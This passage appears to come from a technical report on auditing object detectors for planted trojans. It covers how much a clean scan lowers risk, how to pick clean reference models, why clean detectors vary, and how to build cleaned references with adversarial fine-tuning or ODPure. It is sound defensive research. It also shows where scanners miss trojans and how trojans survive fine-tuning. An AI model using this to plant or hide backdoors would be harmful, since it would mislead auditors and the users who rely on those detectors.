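A failed search still lowers the probability of a trojan, by an amount that depends on how many plausible trojans it would have found. Let π be the probability that the detector was trojaned before the scan, and m the share of trojaned detectors that the scanner misses. Since ODSCAN correctly passed 94.12% of the clean TrojAI models, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a trojan after a clean result:

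P = mπ / (mπ + 0.9412(1 − π))

ODSCAN missed 4.65% of the trojaned TrojAI models. If the same miss rate applied to the suspect model, a clean result would reduce a 10% probability of a trojan to 0.5%. But ODSCAN may be unable to find some kinds of trojan, such as scene-level ones. The table shows how the probability after a clean result changes with the share of these among all plausible trojans, assuming that ODSCAN flags models containing them only as often as it flags clean models.

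| Share of plausible trojans that ODSCAN can't find | Probability of a trojan after a clean result (10% before) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 10% |

If the scan can't detect half of the plausible trojans, a clean result reduces the risk by at most about half. Even if the scan caught every trojan in the other half, the probability that the model is trojaned would still be about 5%. Adding a second method that covers different trojans would therefore help more than improving the first. For example, an auditor could follow ODSCAN with DistScan and the comparison of errors by pairs of objects.

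Nobody knows what share of all trojans a search would find, because that depends on what attackers choose to do. But an auditor can check whether a search works on a particular kind of trojan by running it, with the same settings, on similar detectors known to have one. For polygon patches, the auditor can use the TrojAI models. If the search finds the trojan in 19 of 20 such detectors, its failure on the suspect is good evidence against a trojan of that kind, but if it finds only 5 of 20, the failure is weak evidence.

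If users are still unsure about a detector, fine-tuning it on a few clean images is no substitute for a search that covers the likely triggers, because a trojan can survive the fine-tuning. *BadDet+* tests this with 50 or 100 clean images of traffic signs, repeating each test with ten random selections. In most cases, its disappearance trojans kept an ASR above 40%.

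## What a clean reference has to match

The paired test, the repeated search and DistScan all rely on a reference that behaves as the suspect would if nobody had tampered with it. The ideal reference would have the same architecture, training procedure and images as the suspect, but no trojan. Someone who downloads a detector rarely has such a reference. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the auditor knows the clean training data and the full training recipe, whereas *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the auditor has no trusted model. Neither paper covers object detectors, where a reference can differ from the suspect in more ways.

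### How two clean detectors can differ

| Difference | How it can distort the comparison | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Two detectors trained alike still make different mistakes | Use several references |
| Architecture | A patch's effect may depend on its position more in one design than in another | Use the suspect's architecture |
| Training data | The same colour or object may go with different classes | Train the reference on similar images |
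| Class list | One detector's "van" may be another's "car" | Compare only classes that both define alike |
| Confidence calibration | The same drop in confidence may cross the output threshold in only one detector | Compare at several thresholds |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training can weaken old responses and create new ones | Fine-tune the reference in the same way |

Calibration is how closely a detector's confidence matches its chance of being right. Suppose a clean suspect usually detects people with a confidence of 0.6, while the reference detects them with 0.9. A patch that lowers both by 0.2 pushes the suspect's boxes below a threshold of 0.5 but leaves the reference's boxes above it. At a threshold of 0.3, both detectors would keep their boxes. A strong trojan shows up over a wider range of thresholds because it lowers confidence much further.

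### When different data look like a trojan

Differences in training data are harder to correct. In an invented example, the suspect detector is clean and comes from a city where couriers cycle with square orange boxes on their backs, so in its training images an orange square on someone's back nearly always belongs to a cyclist. The reference comes from a city without such couriers. The auditor stamps an orange square on one pedestrian in each of 200 images.

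| | Pedestrians labelled as cyclists without the patch | With the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 3% | 41% | 38 points |
| Clean reference | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Excess | | | 36 points |

The excess is almost nine standard errors, well above the 5.2 that the large audit described earlier would require. Random patches in other colours would have little effect, so the orange square would also rank first. The paired test would therefore point to a trojan, although nobody planted one. A clean reference from the first city would respond to the square as the suspect does, so the excess would be close to zero.

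Adding references doesn't help if they all lack the same data. Suppose the auditor trains five detectors on images from the second city, and the orange square raises their error rates by 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5 points. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation s is 1.6. A range that should contain the next clean detector with 95% probability is

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

where k is the number of references and t, from Student's distribution, is 2.78 for five of them. This gives −2 to 8 points, so the suspect's 38 still looks like proof of a trojan. But the range describes only clean detectors from the second city.

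DistScan can make the same mistake, although its reference is a set of class counts instead of a model. In the earlier three-class example, the suspect predicted bicycles three times as often as the class counts implied. If the publisher had added its own photographs of cyclists without updating the counts, a clean detector could produce the same divergence.

### How much clean detectors vary

On large datasets, retraining with a new seed barely changes a detector's overall accuracy. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors related to DETR three times each on COCO, and each detector's average precision had a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.15 points. On Cityscapes, a smaller collection of street scenes, *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports an mAP of 51.46 ± 0.82 over five seeds.

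Accuracy varies more when training data are scarce or synthetic. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts detectors to new tasks from a few examples. On a lacrosse dataset, three seeds gave mAPs of 24.10, 11.02 and 13.24. Across eight datasets, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean. In *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications* (2022), six detectors trained on synthetic images generated from the same seed had mAPs between 78.3 and 82.3.

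A handful of references can also make the variation look too small. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) trained one YOLO model five times. For medium-sized objects, the standard deviation in average precision was 0.0030 across the first three runs and 0.0245 across all five. Rare classes were also less stable. Overall mAP had a standard deviation of 0.69 points, while the score for the rarest class differed by 15.5% between the best and worst runs. An auditor who tests a trojan on a rare class therefore needs more references than the variation in overall mAP would suggest.

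Two models with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) defines churn as the share of predictions on which two classifiers disagree, and proves that it can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two classifiers each wrong on 10% of images might agree on every image or disagree on up to 20%. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), retraining chemistry models on new samples of the same data changed 8.0% to 21.8% of predictions, while accuracy moved by only 1.3 to 4.2 points.

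The paired test removes some of this variation because it compares each detector's output on stamped images with its output on unstamped ones. It doesn't remove differences in how clean detectors respond to a patch, and none of the figures above measures those differences. An auditor with several clean references can measure them by running each one on images stamped with the candidate trigger.

Even someone who knows the full training recipe can't reproduce a model exactly. Berta and colleagues point out that parallel computing and numerical effects cause small differences, which could give a dishonest provider cover for a trojan. In their "mystery shopping" scenario, a consumer protection authority orders an image classifier from a provider and supplies the training data. The authority then does the following:

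1. It trains a small pool of clean and trojaned models on its own computers. The clean ones differ only in the random seeds for their initial weights and the order of the training images.
2. It measures the distance between the provider's model and each clean model in the pool, and takes the median as the score.
3. It flags the model if the score is above the threshold that best separates the clean and trojaned models in the pool.

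The best threshold maximises J, which is the share of trojaned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. A perfect threshold has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0. In pools of fewer than 30 models, the best version of the method often separated clean and trojaned models completely.

The choice of distance measure matters as much as the choice of pool. Berta and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the initial weights produced very different decision boundaries. A measure based on those boundaries would make clean models that differ only in their initial weights look unrelated. The most reliable version of their method also requires the provider to use adversarial training, which a company could demand when commissioning a detector but someone downloading a finished one can't.

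### Scanners fitted to their training models

A scanner's cut-offs are also a kind of reference, because its developers choose them using a collection of clean and trojaned models. If the suspect model differs from that collection, the cut-offs may be wrong for it. Reese and colleagues tested this by running each scanner submitted to TrojAI rounds 2, 3 or 4 on models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers.

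Many scanners did well only in the round they were built for. For example, one team's round 3 scanner did poorly in rounds 2 and 4, and another team's round 4 scanner didn't do well in rounds 2 and 3. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's round 2 scanners did poorly on round 4 models, but some of its round 4 scanners also did well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models. By then the team had seen all three kinds of model, so this doesn't show that its scanners would work on a fourth kind.

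Reese and colleagues also compared scores on the training models with scores on round 4's two hidden sets, the test set and the holdout set. Three of the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden sets. The next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and it reached the round's target. Scores on the test set were not much better than scores on the holdout set, so the teams examined don't seem to have gained much by submitting repeatedly.

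Variation within a round caused less trouble. Reese and colleagues fitted decision trees to the results of 14 good scanners from round 4 to estimate how each model setting affected accuracy. The model's architecture shifted accuracy by 0.54% on average, and the source of the background images by 0.89%. The teams' training models covered this variety, so a scanner can probably handle different architectures if its developers include them from the start. No equivalent test exists for object detectors, although ODSCAN's failure on the DistScan models with its default settings suggests the same problem there.

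DistScan works only if clean detectors predict classes in roughly the same proportions as in their training data. Its developers checked this with the clean models from their main test, trained with random learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. In a plot of the Faster R-CNN results, the clean models cluster tightly around the training data, while the trojaned ones lie in a separate region. The reference therefore seems to work despite ordinary differences in training settings. But the developers knew which dataset each model came from, so they didn't test the case where a publisher trained a model on different data from what it claims.

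### References that carry the same trojan

A reference can also be too similar to the suspect. If both detectors derive from the same trojaned model, or were trained on the same poisoned images, the trigger may work on both. Suppose it raises the share of people the suspect misses from 6% to 88%, and the share the reference misses from 5% to 86%. The excess is 82 − 81 = 1 point, so the paired test finds almost no difference.

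The earlier suggestion to discard any patch size that raises the reference's error rate by more than 10 points would make this worse, because it would throw out the real trigger. Before discarding a patch, the auditor should compare its effect on the reference with that of random patches of the same size and in the same place. If the random patches have little effect, covering the person doesn't fully explain the candidate's effect, and both models may share a trojan or a natural weakness. A third detector with a separate history could help show whether clean models commonly respond this way.

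Detectors often share a history because many developers start from a pretrained network. Reese and colleagues think no single organisation can practically vet all the public datasets and pretrained models it uses. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee independence, since the object generation trojans in *BadDet* survived it almost intact. *Lie Detector* cites BadEncoder, an attack that poisons a general-purpose image encoder and so affects the models others build on it. Two detectors from different publishers may therefore have a common source, so the auditor has to check where each one's images and starting weights came from.

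The method in *Lie Detector* compares two models from separate providers without assuming that either is clean. It searches for a pattern that makes the models process images differently. Part of the search uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two networks' internal features:

CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(‖K₁‖² · ‖K₂‖²)

Each matrix K records how similarly one model represents every pair of images, after centring. The numerator sums the products of matching entries, and the denominator removes differences in scale. CKA is 1 if both models produce the same pattern of similarities between images, even if their layers have different sizes, so it can be used to compare different architectures.

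If only one model has a trojan, its trigger should change that model's features much more than the other's. The same should hold if both have trojans with different triggers. But if both respond to the same trigger, the difference may be too small to guide the search. This could happen even with honest providers if the customer gave both the same poisoned dataset.

The attack can also distort the class counts that DistScan uses. In the earlier bus example, a publisher who counted the labels after the attack would report an inflated share of buses, which would match the trojaned detector's predictions. The auditor should therefore take the counts from the original dataset where possible, not from the publisher.

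### Using a cleaned suspect as the reference

An auditor without a suitable reference could try to make one by copying the suspect and removing any trojan from the copy. The copy would have the same architecture, class list and original training data, so most of the differences in the table above would disappear. Two recent defences for detectors might make this possible, but this is an inference from how well they suppress trojans, as neither proposes it.

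The first changes the model. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, assume a trojaned detector and a small set of clean images. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. It picks an object and makes small changes to the pixels inside its box, either to raise the score of a wrong class or to push every class below the output threshold. It favours whichever is easier, since a trojan may have made that error easy to cause.
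2. It fine-tunes the detector on the original and altered images, raising the true class's score for that object and lowering the others.

With 500 clean images from VOC, the best version reduced the median ASR to 16.3%, compared with 94.5% for the best existing method. With 100 images of traffic signs, it reached 3.7%, compared with 65.3%. The repair lowered mAP on clean images by at most about a tenth. It recovered only some of the objects. The median share detected under their true class was 67.6% on VOC and 86.1% on traffic signs.

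The second defence, *ODPure*, leaves the model unchanged and cleans each image:

1. It makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at three strengths.
2. A generative model repairs each copy. It tends to restore ordinary objects but not the trigger.
3. The detector processes all 45 copies, and the method keeps objects whose boxes recur in about the same place in enough of them.

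The auditor would use the suspect detector's own predictions on the cleaned images as the reference. The next table shows the ASR that remains after each defence, as medians for adversarial fine-tuning and as ranges over two detectors and two datasets for *ODPure*.

| Trojan effect | *ODPure*, chessboard trigger | *ODPure*, Poké Ball sticker | Adversarial fine-tuning, VOC | Adversarial fine-tuning, traffic signs |
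|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 1.5–17.4% | 19.8–46.0% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Disappearance | 18.9–28.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 37.9% | 25.1% |
| Appearance | 0% | 6.7–29.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the chessboard trigger, *ODPure* lowered mAP by at most 2.7 points from the clean baseline. In more than half of the tests it raised mAP, by up to 4.7 points, probably because the repair step also sharpened the images. It had more trouble with single-colour patches, which the damage disrupts less.

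A reference doesn't need to be perfectly clean to reveal a strong trojan. If a trigger hides 95% of objects from the suspect and 38% from the repaired copy, the gap is still 57 points. Weak trojans, or those the repair barely affects, could go unnoticed.

The larger problem is false alarms. Adversarial fine-tuning makes the copy more resistant to altered images in general, so a patch may affect the suspect more than the repaired copy even when the suspect is clean. *ODPure* may likewise disrupt an adversarial patch that nobody planted as a trigger. *Lie Detector* uses a related idea to reduce false alarms. It measures how sensitive a model is to fine-tuning to distinguish triggers from adversarial patterns, but it wasn't tested on object detectors.

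The auditor could estimate how much of the gap comes from the cleaning by applying the same procedure to a detector known to be clean. That again requires a trusted model, but it doesn't have to match the suspect as closely, because the auditor compares it only with its own cleaned copy. For example, if the gap is 57 points for the suspect and 50 for the clean detector, most of the suspect's gap probably comes from the cleaning.

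*ODPure* is also too slow for a large search. Testing one candidate at one size and position on 200 stamped images requires 9,000 repaired copies. Testing the earlier audit's 50 candidates at three sizes and five positions would require 6.75 million, so an auditor would have to use this comparison only on the few patches that already look suspicious.
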